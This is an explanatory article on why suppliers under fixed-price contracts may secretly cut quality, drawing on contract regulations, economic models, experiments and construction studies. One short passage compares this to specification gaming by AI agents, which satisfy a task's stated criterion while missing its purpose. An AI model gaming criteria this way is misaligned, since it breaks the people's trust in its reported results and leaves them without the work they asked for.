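# Quality Shading under Fixed-Price Contracts in Construction and IT Outsourcing, and Its Parallels in AI Agents

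## What is quality shading under a fixed-price contract?

Quality shading means deliberately delivering lower quality than the buyer expects, in ways that the contract does not rule out and inspection does not detect. The term is used mostly for things people buy before they exist, such as buildings, roads, cleaning services and software. Fixed-price contracts attract the most suspicion because the supplier receives the same sum whatever it spends, so it keeps any money it saves.

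A homeowner agrees to pay a mason $6,000 for a brick garden wall ten metres long and a metre and a half high, on a concrete footing. The written description contains no other details. The mason can meet it while using less cement in the mortar, pouring a shallow footing, or filling the joints properly only at the face, where they show. When he finishes, the wall is straight and the right size, and the homeowner sees nothing wrong until it begins to lean some winters later.

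A web form can go wrong in the same way. The customer asks for a form that takes a name, an address and a payment, and she tries it once with her own name. Handling accented surnames and preventing a double charge when somebody presses the button twice both take work that she did not specify or test.

### Who pays when the work costs more than expected

Suppose the mason expects to spend $5,000 on the wall and make a $1,000 profit, but something goes wrong and the job costs $1,500 more than he expected. The main types of contract differ in who pays the extra $1,500.

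Under a fixed-price contract, which builders also call a lump-sum contract, the supplier delivers a specified result for a price set in advance and pays for any overrun. Section *16.202-1 Description* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US federal purchasing, assigns the contractor "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs" and any profit or loss. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Contract Types* (2010) that a contractor whose costs exceed the price must finish at a loss or default, unless a clause in the contract adjusts the price.

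A unit-price contract splits the risk between buyer and supplier. The supplier bids a price for each item, such as a cubic metre of concrete, and the buyer pays for the quantities the job actually uses. Luo and Takahashi (2019), in *Bidding for Contracts under Uncertain Demand*, describe how the Florida Department of Transportation buys small road projects under both unit-price and fixed-price contracts. For a unit-price contract, the department's engineers estimate the quantities, each bidder quotes its unit prices, and the lowest total wins. If the job needs more of a listed item than estimated, the department pays for the extra at the quoted price. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor would supply the extra at its own cost.

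The remaining contract types put nearly all the risk on the buyer. In a cost-plus contract, common in construction, the buyer repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. In a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays an hourly rate that includes the supplier's profit, plus the cost of materials. According to eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Contracts*, when a job takes longer than planned, the cost-plus contractor's profit stays the same, while the time-and-materials contractor's profit grows. US federal buyers may therefore use time-and-materials contracts only with a ceiling price, and the regulation's *16.601 Time-and-materials contracts* (2026) requires them to monitor the work because the contractor has "no positive profit incentive" to control costs.

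The table applies each contract type to the wall in two cases. In the first, the ground is soft and the footing needs three more cubic metres of concrete, which cost the mason $1,500 ($600 in materials and $900 in labour). In the second, the ground is fine, but his crew wastes $1,500 of labour. The unit price for the footing is $550 a cubic metre, the cost-plus fee is a flat $1,000, and the hourly rate is a third above his labour cost.

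| Contract | Soft ground: buyer pays | Soft ground: mason's profit | Slow crew: buyer pays | Slow crew: mason's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price | $6,000 | −$500 | $6,000 | −$500 |
| Unit-price | $7,650 | $1,150 | $6,000 | −$500 |
| Cost-plus | $7,500 | $1,000 | $7,500 | $1,000 |
| Time-and-materials | $7,800 | $1,300 | $8,000 | $1,500 |

The type of contract also determines who keeps any savings. If the mason spends $400 less on cement and care, a fixed price lets him keep the $400. Under cost-plus, the saving goes to the homeowner, so he gains nothing by skimping. A unit price protects the homeowner only partly, because she pays for each cubic metre that goes into the ground, but the mason still keeps whatever he saves by making it weaker.

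Real contracts often mix these types. Kautz (2009), in *The Impact of Pricing and Opportunistic Behavior on Information Systems Development*, interviewed twelve people at seven Danish IT companies and found five pricing structures in use, including a fixed price with separate payment for extra work and an hourly contract with an upper limit. The buyer pays for the certainty of a fixed price. One project leader told Kautz that his company adds 10 to 15 percent to cover unexpected costs, and up to 25 percent on very uncertain tasks.

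Governments still favor fixed prices. On April 30, 2026, the US president signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), which made fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies and required written justification for any other type. According to the order, fixed-price contracts push contractors to control costs and deliver quickly, and they come with clearly defined outcomes. The rewritten purchasing rules, in the *FAR Overhaul* of Part 16, likewise describe a firm fixed price as suitable where the buyer has "clearly defined functional or detailed specifications". Where the buyer lacks them, the contractor is under just as much pressure to cut costs, and that pressure falls on whatever the buyer left undefined.

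### From the statement of work to the defects period

A job under contract starts with a statement of work, in which the buyer sets out what the supplier must deliver. The statement for a road may include drawings and quantities for every item, while the one for the garden wall was a single sentence. Florida's project managers choose the type of contract at this stage, and their guideline reserves fixed prices for projects "with low risk of unforeseen conditions".

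Suppliers then bid, and in much public purchasing the lowest price wins. *How to Award Contracts When You're Concerned about Quality* (Kellogg Insight, 2024) summarises research which found that this rule serves the buyer badly when quality matters but is hard to verify, because worse suppliers can underbid better ones.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.246-12 Inspection of Construction* (2026) requires the contractor to run its own inspection system and allows the government, as the buyer, to inspect work in progress at any reasonable time. The contractor must replace nonconforming work at its own expense unless the government agrees to accept it at an adjusted price.

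A change order is an agreed change to the work, and usually to the price, after the contract is signed. The British call it a variation, and IT firms call it a change request. Luo and Takahashi give the example of a storm that damages materials on site. The Florida project manager writes up the extra work, the reason for it, the cost and the added time, and the two sides may have to negotiate because nobody quoted a price for storm repairs. A claim is more adversarial, because the contractor demands extra money or time that it says the contract already entitles it to, and the buyer may disagree.

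The next step is acceptance, when the buyer formally takes the work as performance of the contract. The work must first meet the acceptance criteria, which are stated tests or conditions. For example, the wall must have the right dimensions, and the form must store an order and send a receipt. Federal buyers can also accept work conditionally, as defined in section 46.101 of the regulation, and give the contractor a deadline for correcting what is wrong or missing.

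Acceptance matters because it is hard to undo. Under the federal construction clause, it is final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and any rights under a warranty. A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed, while a patent defect is one that it would have. The cases collected by the law firm Cohen Seglias define latent defects narrowly. One contract appeals board held a defect patent because the government could have found it "without undue effort". A defect that the buyer knew about at acceptance also counts as patent, even if an ordinary inspection would have missed it. So a buyer who accepts work without inspecting it may lose the right to complain about defects that an inspection would have revealed.

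Many contracts include a defects period after acceptance, during which the supplier must repair faults that appear. The buyer sometimes still holds part of the price (retainage) during this time. If mortar fails in its sixth winter, the defects period will usually have ended.

### Quality that nobody can prove

Quality is verifiable if the parties can write it into the contract and an outsider, such as a judge, can establish whether the supplier delivered it. The length of a wall is verifiable because anyone with a tape measure can settle a dispute about it. Unverifiable quality matters just as much to the buyer, but she either cannot write it into the contract or cannot prove to a court that it is missing.

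Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, distinguish between the letter and the spirit of a contract. They call performance within the letter "perfunctory" and performance within the spirit "consummate", and they assume that a court can enforce only perfunctory performance. In their example, a judge can determine whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not how good the cake was.

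In Hart and Moore's model, the buyer and seller both know everything relevant, and only an outsider does not. Wedding guests, for example, know how good the cake was. A homeowner who does not know what is in her mortar has less information than the buyer in this model. Some quality is hard to judge even when people can observe it directly. Jensen and Stonecash (2004), in *The Efficiency of Public Sector Outsourcing Contracts*, give the example of office cleaning, which a buyer can measure only by looking, and inspectors can disagree about whether the same floor is clean.

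Whether quality is verified also depends on the cost of inspection. A laboratory could test the mortar, and an excavator could expose the footing, but hardly anybody does this for a $6,000 wall. Large buyers face the same choice. The federal construction clause lets the government tear out finished work to inspect it. If the work is defective through the contractor's fault, the contractor pays for the examination and the rebuilding. If the work is sound, the government pays, and it grants extra time if the examination caused a delay. An inspector with only a suspicion therefore has reason to hesitate, and plenty of quality that a court could verify goes unverified.

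### What counts as shading

Missing a requirement is legally different from disappointing an expectation. The US Department of Transportation's purchasing rules, in *Subpart 1246.1*, define a defect as any condition "not in compliance with the requirements of the contract". The garden wall therefore has no defect if nobody specified the mortar. In its purest form, shading leaves the buyer worse off without the supplier breaking any written term.

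Quality shading excludes open breach and fraud. A mason who stops after building only part of a wall has openly breached the contract, and the homeowner can see the missing section and withhold payment. Fraud requires a lie, such as a forged test certificate or second-hand bricks sold as new. A hidden breach, however, can also be shading. If the drawing calls for a footing 600 millimetres deep and the mason pours 450 and covers it over, he has broken the contract, whether or not anyone ever digs. He has also shaded quality in the sense used here, because he deliberately cut it where he expected no inspection. Studies that count hidden defects years later therefore often can't establish whether the supplier exploited a gap in the contract's terms or a gap in inspection.

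Honest error is harder to rule out because researchers seldom observe intent. A mason who misreads the drawing leaves the same shallow footing as one who wants to save on concrete. The literature on public services has a "quality-shading hypothesis", but Beuve and Chever, in *Competition, Contract Design and Quality of Outsourced Services*, state it as the idea that outsourcing saves money through lower quality, with no mention of motive. The evidence for that hypothesis is mixed. Jensen and Stonecash cite some studies that found shading, along with a large Australian review from 1996 that found service improved in some cases and worsened in others. The review attributed the declines to poor specifications and weak monitoring. That is a fair reason to think the problem is preventable, but it does not rule out shading, because a poor specification gives a supplier room to shade.

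Savings that the buyer has agreed to are not shading either. A contractor on a federal building project who sees a cheaper way to do something can submit a value engineering change proposal. If the government accepts the proposal on a fixed-price job, it takes 45 percent of the net saving and the contractor keeps the rest, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.248-3 Value Engineering-Construction* (2026). The mason could have done much the same by telling the homeowner that a thinner mix would save $400 and asking whether she wanted it.

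Economists use the word "shading" in two other ways. In auction theory, bid shading means offering less than the item is worth to the bidder, so that winning leaves some profit. Hart and Moore use "shading" to mean that a party who feels shortchanged withholds goodwill that no court can enforce. For example, a caterer might skimp on a cake's ingredients or refuse to discuss a last-minute worry. Buyers can also shade by refusing small concessions.

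In Hart and Moore's model, suppliers shade out of grievance, and good performance is assumed to cost them about the same as grudging performance. A contract that fixes the outcome precisely gives the supplier less reason to feel cheated, so rigid terms reduce shading in the model. From here on, "shading" means deliberately cutting quality to save money, though a contractor who is losing money on a job may well have both motives.

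### Four behaviours

Complaints about fixed-price suppliers tend to involve four kinds of conduct. The most familiar is spending less on materials and workmanship, as when a mason uses cheaper mortar.

Minimal testing is a similar form of quality shading. The supplier runs the checks that the buyer will ask to see and few others, which saves labour now but leaves the buyer to find the faults. For example, a web developer who tests her form with only one ordinary name may not know what she has left broken.

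A supplier can also read the statement of work narrowly and deliver only what its words require. In Kautz's interviews, developers described aiming for the minimum requirements, or cutting functions, when a fixed-price project ran short of time. A project manager gave the standard reply to a customer who wants more: "that's what you described and that's what you get".

The fourth behaviour is recovering money through change orders and claims. Unlike the others, it raises the price and need not lower quality. A change order is not suspicious in itself. In Florida, for example, the department, not the contractor, initiates more than 95 percent of the quantity adjustments on unit-price contracts.

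Charging extra for work outside the statement of work belongs with the other three because it starts from the same gap between what the buyer wrote and what she meant. Once a supplier decides that some work falls outside the statement, it can leave the work out or charge extra for it. The project manager who spoke to Kautz described offices full of people who do nothing but manage requirements and who answer each new word from the customer with "well, that will be expensive". A supplier may even bid below cost because it expects to charge for such extras. Whether the supplier omits the work or charges for it, the buyer gets less for her money than the original price led her to expect, and a study that looked only at quality would miss the extra charges.

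Some of this conduct may have a parallel in AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. In specification gaming, an agent meets the stated criterion for a task but misses the task's purpose.

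## Why would a fixed price make a supplier lower quality?

If a mason working for a fixed price saves $400 on cement, he keeps the money. Economists have studied how much he will skimp and whether the buyer loses more than the mason gains. Some treat skimping as a way to save money and others as a response to feeling cheated, and the two groups reach opposite conclusions about fixed prices.

### The profit in cutting hidden quality

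*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a private contractor. The two sides sign a contract for a basic service at a set price. Later the contractor may find a cheaper way to do the job, such as hiring fewer guards, and the contract is vague enough to allow this. The government cannot prove the resulting loss of quality in court.

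Let e be the effort that the contractor puts into finding savings, counted in money. That effort cuts his costs by c(e) and lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the buyer. The price stays the same whatever he does, so he chooses e to maximise

c(e) − e.

Society, which here means the buyer and the contractor together, does best where e maximises

c(e) − b(e) − e.

The contractor ignores the damage, b(e), because the buyer bears all of it. He keeps looking for savings until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar. The two sides together would do better if he stopped sooner, when another dollar of effort saves just enough to cover that dollar and the damage it does.

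Suppose a builder has a fixed price for a school. If he puts effort e into cutting costs, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, he saves c(e) = 10√e and lowers the school's quality by b(e) = 5√e, so every $2 he saves removes $1 of quality. He keeps the savings, so he adds effort until another $1 of it saves only $1. This happens when the slope of 10√e, which is 5/√e, equals 1, at e = 25. The best level for society also accounts for the lost quality, so it is where the slope of 10√e − 5√e, which is 2.5/√e, equals 1, at e = 6.25.

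| Effort, e | Cost saving, c(e) | Quality lost, b(e) | Builder's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 16 | 40 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 36 | 60 | 30 | 24 | −6 |

The builder chooses 25 and earns an extra $25,000. The school loses $25,000 of quality, so together they gain nothing. If he had stopped at 6.25, he would have earned $6,250 less and the school would have been $12,500 better off. The school could pay him $9,000 to stop at 6.25, and both would be better off. They can't make that deal because no court could tell whether he had kept it.

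Hart and colleagues assume that damage grows at least in proportion to effort, which is not true of a square root. With the simpler damage function b(e) = e, which meets their assumption, the builder still chooses an effort of 25, for a combined gain of 0, and the best choice is still 6.25, for a combined gain of 12.5.

The contract price appears in neither formula. A builder skimps just as much at a high price as at a low one, because a dollar saved is worth a dollar either way. The buyer in the model foresees the skimping, and the price at signing allows for it, but she would gladly pay for better work if a court could enforce the promise.

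The model probably understates the damage from the worst kinds of shading, because Hart and colleagues assume that cost cutting always saves more than it damages. Under that assumption, once the builder has found a cheaper method, the two sides together are better off using it, and the waste is the excessive effort that went into finding it. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some plausible cases, such as a contractor who fails to train prison guards and causes harm greater than the saving. It also rules out a shallow footing that eventually brings down a wall.

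### Why a contractor may also improve quality

In Hart and colleagues' model, the contractor can also put effort i into improving the service, which creates a benefit β(i), net of any extra running costs. The contract doesn't mention the improvement, so he gets paid for it only if the buyer agrees, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the benefit equally. He therefore maximises ½β(i) − i, and does too little because he puts in all of the effort and receives half of the benefit.

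A government employee usually has even less reason to look for improvements. He needs his employer's permission for any change, and the employer can replace him and still use part of his idea. Let λ be the share of the idea's value that would be lost without him. He can bargain only over that share and gets half of it, so his reward is λ/2 of the net benefit. The same applies to cost cutting, where the employer considers the damage to quality, b(e), before agreeing. The employee therefore takes b(e) into account, but he has little reason to look for savings.

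If β(i) = 10√i and λ = ½ in the school example, the contractor's improvements are worth 25, which exactly offsets the 25 of damage from his cost cutting. The employee's improvements are worth only 12.5, but his cost cutting does about 3 of damage, so quality rises by more than 9 and he builds the better school.

If cost cutting is less harmful, with b(e) = 2√e, the contractor does 10 of damage and quality rises by 15 overall. The employee does 2 of damage and quality rises by 10.5 overall. This time the contractor builds the better school, and at lower cost. Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower with the contractor, while quality may be higher or lower. They suggest that in most cases private provision arguably improves both.

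The contractor can also be the better choice even when quality is lower. In the more harmful case, where the employee built the better school, the combined gain from this effort is still 18.75 with the contractor, compared with about 13.7 with the employee. A study that measures only defects therefore cannot show which arrangement was better overall.

The comparison so far is between a contractor and an employee, but a buyer may instead be choosing between a fixed price and cost-plus. Hart and colleagues rule out cost-plus by assuming that nobody outside can verify the contractor's costs, but their reasoning is easy to extend. If the school could check the builder's costs and repay them, he would put no effort into finding savings, so the combined gain from cost cutting would be zero, the same as under the fixed price in the table. With these square-root curves, a fixed price is better whenever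 a dollar saved does less than 50 cents of damage, and cost-plus is better whenever it does more.

Competition after the work has begun would give a contractor less reason to cut quality. If customers can judge quality for themselves and move to another supplier, he has to accept a lower price for worse work, so cutting quality costs him money too. A supplier who hopes for repeat work has a similar reason to maintain quality. Neither incentive helps much with a footing that nobody will see, or with a building that a client commissions once in a lifetime.

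### Work that nobody measures

Quality can also fall without anyone intending it, because people focus on what they are paid for. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The teachers may work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the test does not cover. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise produce more pieces but of lower quality.

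Holmstrom and Milgrom often recommend a "fixed wage", meaning pay that does not vary with results. This is nearly the opposite of a fixed-price contract, which gives the contractor the strongest possible incentive to control costs. He can measure each saving to the cent in his own accounts, but there is no comparable measure of how carefully he does the work inside a wall or how clear a program's code is.

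Holmstrom and Milgrom model an extreme case, a home remodelling job in which the contractor divides his time between finishing punctually, which the owner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. He is willing to work a certain number of hours without extra reward and doesn't mind how he divides them, so if there is no bonus, he does as the owner asks. If she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on it pays better than an hour spent on detail, so he stops attending to detail altogether. The model assumes that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the owner, so she does best to offer no bonus.

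Real contractors are less single-minded than this, but the argument may explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality, which makes it safer for them to reward speed. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline would soon lapse.

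They derive a general rule for the size of the bonus too. When the measure is exact, the right bonus for another unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction comes from the supplier's costs of effort and is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. If an hour of measured work is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth $160 an hour, the bonus should be $20. If the unmeasured work were worth $200 an hour, the bonus should be zero.

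Doing more of one task can also make the other easier, in which case the fraction is negative and the bonus should exceed $100. For example, a programmer might write automatic checks early because they save her hours of hunting for mistakes later, and her customer would get more reliable software. A strong incentive to save money would then raise quality. Whether a fixed price harms quality therefore depends on whether saving money and doing good work compete for the same hours, which can differ between a bricklayer and a programmer.

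### Simple jobs and complex ones

Plans change during most large projects, and changing them costs more under a fixed-price contract. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) present a model, based on private construction, in which the buyer must pay for a comprehensive design. A fixed price helps to control costs, but if the design turns out to be wrong or incomplete, the two sides face an expensive renegotiation. They conclude that cost-plus contracts suit complex projects and fixed-price contracts suit simple ones.

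Chakravarty and MacLeod (2006), in *Construction Contracts*, describe the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts as a choice about when to pay. With a fixed price, the buyer pays for careful planning at the start, while with cost-plus, the buyer saves on renegotiation later. The later costs can be substantial. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated that adapting highway paving contracts cost between 7.5 and 14 percent of the winning bid.

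Standard form contracts can reduce those costs. Chakravarty and MacLeod imagine a homeowner who hires a painter for $5,000 to paint her house bright pink. After the painter has bought the paint for $1,000, the homeowner learns that local rules allow only light grey and that a pink house would bring a $10,000 fine. If the painter could insist on pink, she would have to pay him a large sum to agree to grey. Under standard American form contracts and ordinary US contract law, she can order grey and pay for the new paint. The painter makes the same $1,000 profit he expected, and she still ends up $1,000 better off.

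Under these forms an owner can have a wall moved a few inches at no charge, as long as the move has little effect on costs. The contractor can't refuse a bigger change, but the owner must compensate him for the extra costs, which he has to document. This weakens the case against fixed prices for complex jobs but doesn't remove it, because the two sides can still argue over what a change cost.

Bajari and Tadelis were explaining the choice of contract, so their result reveals little directly about shading, but it matters a great deal for comparing defects in fixed-price and cost-plus jobs. If buyers choose as the model predicts, fixed-price jobs will tend to be simpler. Simple jobs have fewer things to go wrong, so fixed-price jobs could show fewer defects even if their contractors skimped more. Buyers who put complex, half-designed jobs under a fixed price would skew the comparison the other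 way.

### Why a fixed price might reduce shading

In Hart and Moore's model, suppliers shade out of grievance. People judge an outcome against the best one the contract allowed, and for every dollar they fall short, they inflict θ dollars of harm on the other side, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, the seller can make it for nothing, and they leave the price open until delivery. The buyer feels entitled to pay nothing, and the seller feels entitled to $100. If they settle on $60, the buyer feels $60 short and the seller feels $40 short. If θ is 0.2, each does 20 cents of harm to the other for every dollar they feel short. The buyer imposes $12 of costs on the seller, and the seller lowers quality by an amount worth $8 to the buyer, for a total loss of $20. The buyer can't reduce that total by offering more money, because her resentment would grow by as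 much as the seller's shrank.

If the parties fix the price when they sign, the loss disappears, because each side gets exactly what it agreed to and has nothing better to compare it with. Hart and Moore argue that this works because the parties sign under competition. Six months before a wedding, there are many caterers and many weddings, so both sides can accept the going rate as reasonable. If they waited until the week before, they would have no one else to deal with, and any price would seem imposed. A contractor who suffers the winner's curse, winning the job because he underestimated its cost more than his rivals did, may find the going rate harder to accept.

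In the model, a fixed price can prevent a worthwhile deal because either side may walk away. Suppose the buyer values the item at $20 and the price is fixed at $9. If the seller's cost turns out to be $10, he refuses to deliver. A contract that allowed any price from $9 to $10 would have saved the deal. But if his cost turns out to be zero, the same range gives them a dollar to quarrel over. The best contract balances the risk of losing deals against the risk of such quarrels.

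A fixed-price contract settles the price, but its statement of work may leave the product open to interpretation. By Hart and Moore's logic, the buyer will then feel entitled to the most generous reading and the supplier to the narrowest. They expect parties to fix the price more often than the details of the product, because the conflict over price is sharper. But a fixed price for a vaguely described website could still leave plenty of room for grievance, and only a contract that is tight on both price and content clearly gets the benefit they describe.

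### A laboratory test of grievance

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points – Experimental Evidence*, tested Hart and Moore's idea on 136 students in Zurich, who played buyers and sellers for real money. Each of the five sessions had 15 rounds. The experimenters randomly formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Each buyer wanted one item and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete.

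In each round, the buyer first chose either a rigid contract, with one fixed price, or a flexible contract, with a range of prices. The sellers then competed in an auction in which the price rose from 35 points until one of them accepted it. The accepted price became the fixed price in a rigid contract or the minimum price in a flexible one, where the maximum was always 140 points.

The seller's costs were then drawn at random and were low (20 points) in 80 percent of cases and high (80 points) in the rest. Under a rigid contract, a sale was possible only when costs were low. Otherwise, each side received 10 points. Under a flexible contract, the buyer could always choose a price that covered the costs. After seeing the price, the seller chose between normal quality, worth 140 points to the buyer, and low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more than normal quality.

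The results were quite different from what self-interest alone would predict. A seller who cared only about his points would never give up 5 of them to deliver something worse. If all sellers were like that, buyers would earn an average of 93 points from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one, so they should always have chosen the flexible one.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
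| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Low quality when costs were low | 6% | 25% |
| Low quality when costs were high | No sale | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit over all rounds | 77.9 | 68.9 |

Buyers with flexible contracts paid more and still got low quality four times as often as buyers with rigid contracts. When they offered a price near the minimum, fewer than 60 percent of sellers delivered normal quality. They had to offer about 75 points to get the reliability that buyers with rigid contracts got for about 40. Buyers still chose the rigid contract only half the time, though its share rose from 38 percent in the first round to 55 percent in the last. About half of the buyers said afterwards that they had not wanted to risk ending up with only 10 points.

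All 68 sellers delivered under both types of contract, so the difference did not arise because spiteful sellers preferred flexible contracts. Fifty-one sellers never chose low quality under a rigid contract, but 24 of them chose it at least once under a flexible one. Only 10 sellers clearly contradicted the theory.

Fehr and colleagues also discuss an earlier bargaining experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher that had a similar result. One player proposed how to divide 10 points, and the other could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. About 45 percent of players rejected an 8–2 split when the proposer could have offered an equal one, but only 18 percent did when he had no fairer option. In the Zurich experiment, the buyers had chosen to be bound by a fixed price, but the sellers still didn't seem to hold the low price against them.

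The experiment by Fehr and colleagues is good evidence that an open price can cause grievance and that grievance can lower quality. It is much weaker evidence about fixed-price contractors. The researchers deliberately made low quality more expensive to provide, so that self-interest could not explain it, whereas a builder who pours less concrete saves money. They considered making low quality slightly cheaper instead but left that version to future work.

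The rigid contracts also protected sellers from losses. When costs rose above the price, no sale took place and the seller received his 10 points. A real fixed-price contractor usually has to finish the job and absorb the overrun, and that is probably when he is most likely to cut corners. The experimenters varied how flexible the price was but not how vaguely the contract described the product, so the results don't show what happens when a fixed price is combined with a vague statement of work. They note that other settings, such as a higher chance of high costs, could easily have made flexible contracts more profitable for buyers.

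### Telling the explanations apart

All three motives could operate on the same building site, but they lead to different expectations about where shading should turn up.

| Explanation | Shading should be common when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving money (Hart and colleagues) | The supplier keeps the savings, and a cheaper method lowers quality that the buyer can't prove | Hidden quality is no worse under a fixed price than on similar cost-plus jobs |
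| Competing tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Pay depends strongly on measured results, and unmeasured work needs the same hours | Unmeasured quality holds up after the buyer adds a bonus for speed or cost |
| Grievance (Hart and Moore) | The contract leaves price or content open, and a party gets less than the best outcome it allowed | Suppliers shade just as often under tight terms, even when they save nothing by it |

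Raising the fixed price is another way to test why suppliers skimp. If they skimp only to save money, a higher price will not improve quality, since they receive the extra money whatever they do. If they skimp because they feel cheated, a higher price should help, as it did under the flexible contracts in Zurich. In the model of Hart and colleagues, contractors who are losing money have no more reason to skimp than profitable ones. If loss-making jobs turned out to have many more hidden defects, that would suggest a cause the model leaves out, such as grievance or a shortage of cash.

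The cost-saving model and Hart and Moore's model differ most clearly on jobs with a fixed price and a precise description, where the supplier could still save money somewhere no inspector will look. The first predicts shading, and the second predicts little or none. Researchers could settle this by comparing the same firms on similar jobs under both types of contract and inspecting the hidden parts of the finished work. Comparing jobs for which buyers chose the contract type would be much less informative, because Bajari and Tadelis would expect buyers to choose fixed prices for the simple ones.

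## Do contractors build worse under a fixed price, and does inspection catch it?

Studies that compare fixed-price with cost-plus construction offer only weak evidence that fixed-price contractors build worse, because they cover different firms on different jobs and rely on what people noticed at the time. There is much better evidence that builders leave things out where nobody will look, and that ordinary inspection often misses these omissions.

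### Comparing contract types

*Impact of Various Construction Contract Clauses* (1987) examines how the type of contract and 96 individual clauses affected cost, schedule, quality, safety, and the satisfaction of owner and contractor on 36 very large construction projects. Some of the projects had fixed prices, and others repaid the contractor's costs. Ninety-six clauses and six outcomes make 576 pairs, which is a lot to test with only 36 projects, and about 29 of the pairs would pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance by chance alone. The study is more useful for identifying which clauses deserve attention than for judging fixed prices.

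*Wartime Construction Project Outcomes as a Function of Contract Type* (Hoff, Hammond et al., 2016) compared 25 building projects that the US Air Force managed in Afghanistan, 11 with fixed-price contracts and 14 with cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The average price at signing was $25.5 million. Government engineers wrote daily reports on each site, and the study counted the problems they recorded. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if contract type had no effect.

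| Problems recorded per project | Fixed-price | Cost-plus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and asphalt surfaces | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Foundations | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Electrical | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.56 |
| Mechanical | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Water, sewer and storm drains | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| Structural | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| Interior finishing | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Exterior finishing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
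| Design submissions | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Contract administration | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.03 |

Hoff and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the building work, which the first eight rows cover. But fixed-price projects averaged more faults in seven of those rows, and their eight averages add up to 18.1 faults per project, compared with 12.7 under cost-plus. With so few projects, a few very bad sites could produce that gap by chance. One project had 28 electrical faults, while at least half had no more than one. The study therefore doesn't show that fixed-price contractors built worse, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable difference either.

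The clear differences were in design submissions and contract administration. Fixed-price contractors often submitted designs late or without addressing the government's comments. They then started building before the designs were approved, sometimes by months, knowingly risking having to redo work at their own expense. Hoff and colleagues think the contractors did this to stay on schedule and avoid penalties. Cost-plus contractors had less reason to take this risk because their fee was safe. The daily reports did not suggest that starting early harmed the buildings.

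Fixed-price projects also had smaller cost overruns, as buyers want. Their final cost was on average 13 percent above the initial price, compared with 48 percent for cost-plus projects.

The fixed-price and cost-plus sites looked fairly similar at the start, with almost the same average price and planned duration, which makes the comparison fairer. The cost-plus sites were apparently no riskier either. They lost an average of 4 days to security incidents and the fixed-price sites lost 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers may still have matched the contract to the job, as Bajari and Tadelis would expect, and Hoff and colleagues did not measure how complete the designs were when the contracts were signed.

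A more serious weakness is that the reports contain only what an engineer saw and wrote down. Hoff and colleagues cite earlier research finding that owners tend to be less involved in fixed-price projects. If the engineers in Afghanistan also paid less attention to fixed-price sites, they would have recorded fewer faults there even if the quality of work was the same.

Hoff and colleagues found only one other wartime comparison, and it reached the opposite conclusion about quality. Jaszkowiak (2012) surveyed the government's construction managers, who said that cost-plus projects tended to produce better buildings. Hoff and colleagues suggest that the results differ because she collected overall impressions and they counted recorded deficiencies. Neither method would detect a defect that everyone had missed, such as a shallow footing.

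### Digging up the road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, dug into roads to measure their hidden quality. He studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to surface a dirt road with layers of sand, rocks and gravel. Once the gravel is down, a passer-by can see that the road is finished but not how much rock is underneath.

After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes at random places in each road and measured the layers. They multiplied the material per square metre by the road's area to estimate the total. Surveyors collected local prices for the materials, and villagers reported what the project had paid its workers. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had actually cost and compared that with what the village said it had spent.

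Some material is always lost even when nobody steals it, for example when sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, Olken built four 60-metre test roads, measured everything that went into them, and had engineers dig them up later. He then adjusted his estimates so that a road built without theft would show nothing missing.

His measure of missing spending was

ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost).

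In villages that had only the usual small chance of an audit, the average was 0.277. At that average, a village that reported spending $8,000 put only about $6,070 into the road. The prices in the accounts were almost exactly right, and all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. Olken points out that prices are much easier to check than quantities. Anyone can ask a supplier what a truckload of rock costs, but it is hard to count the truckloads afterwards.

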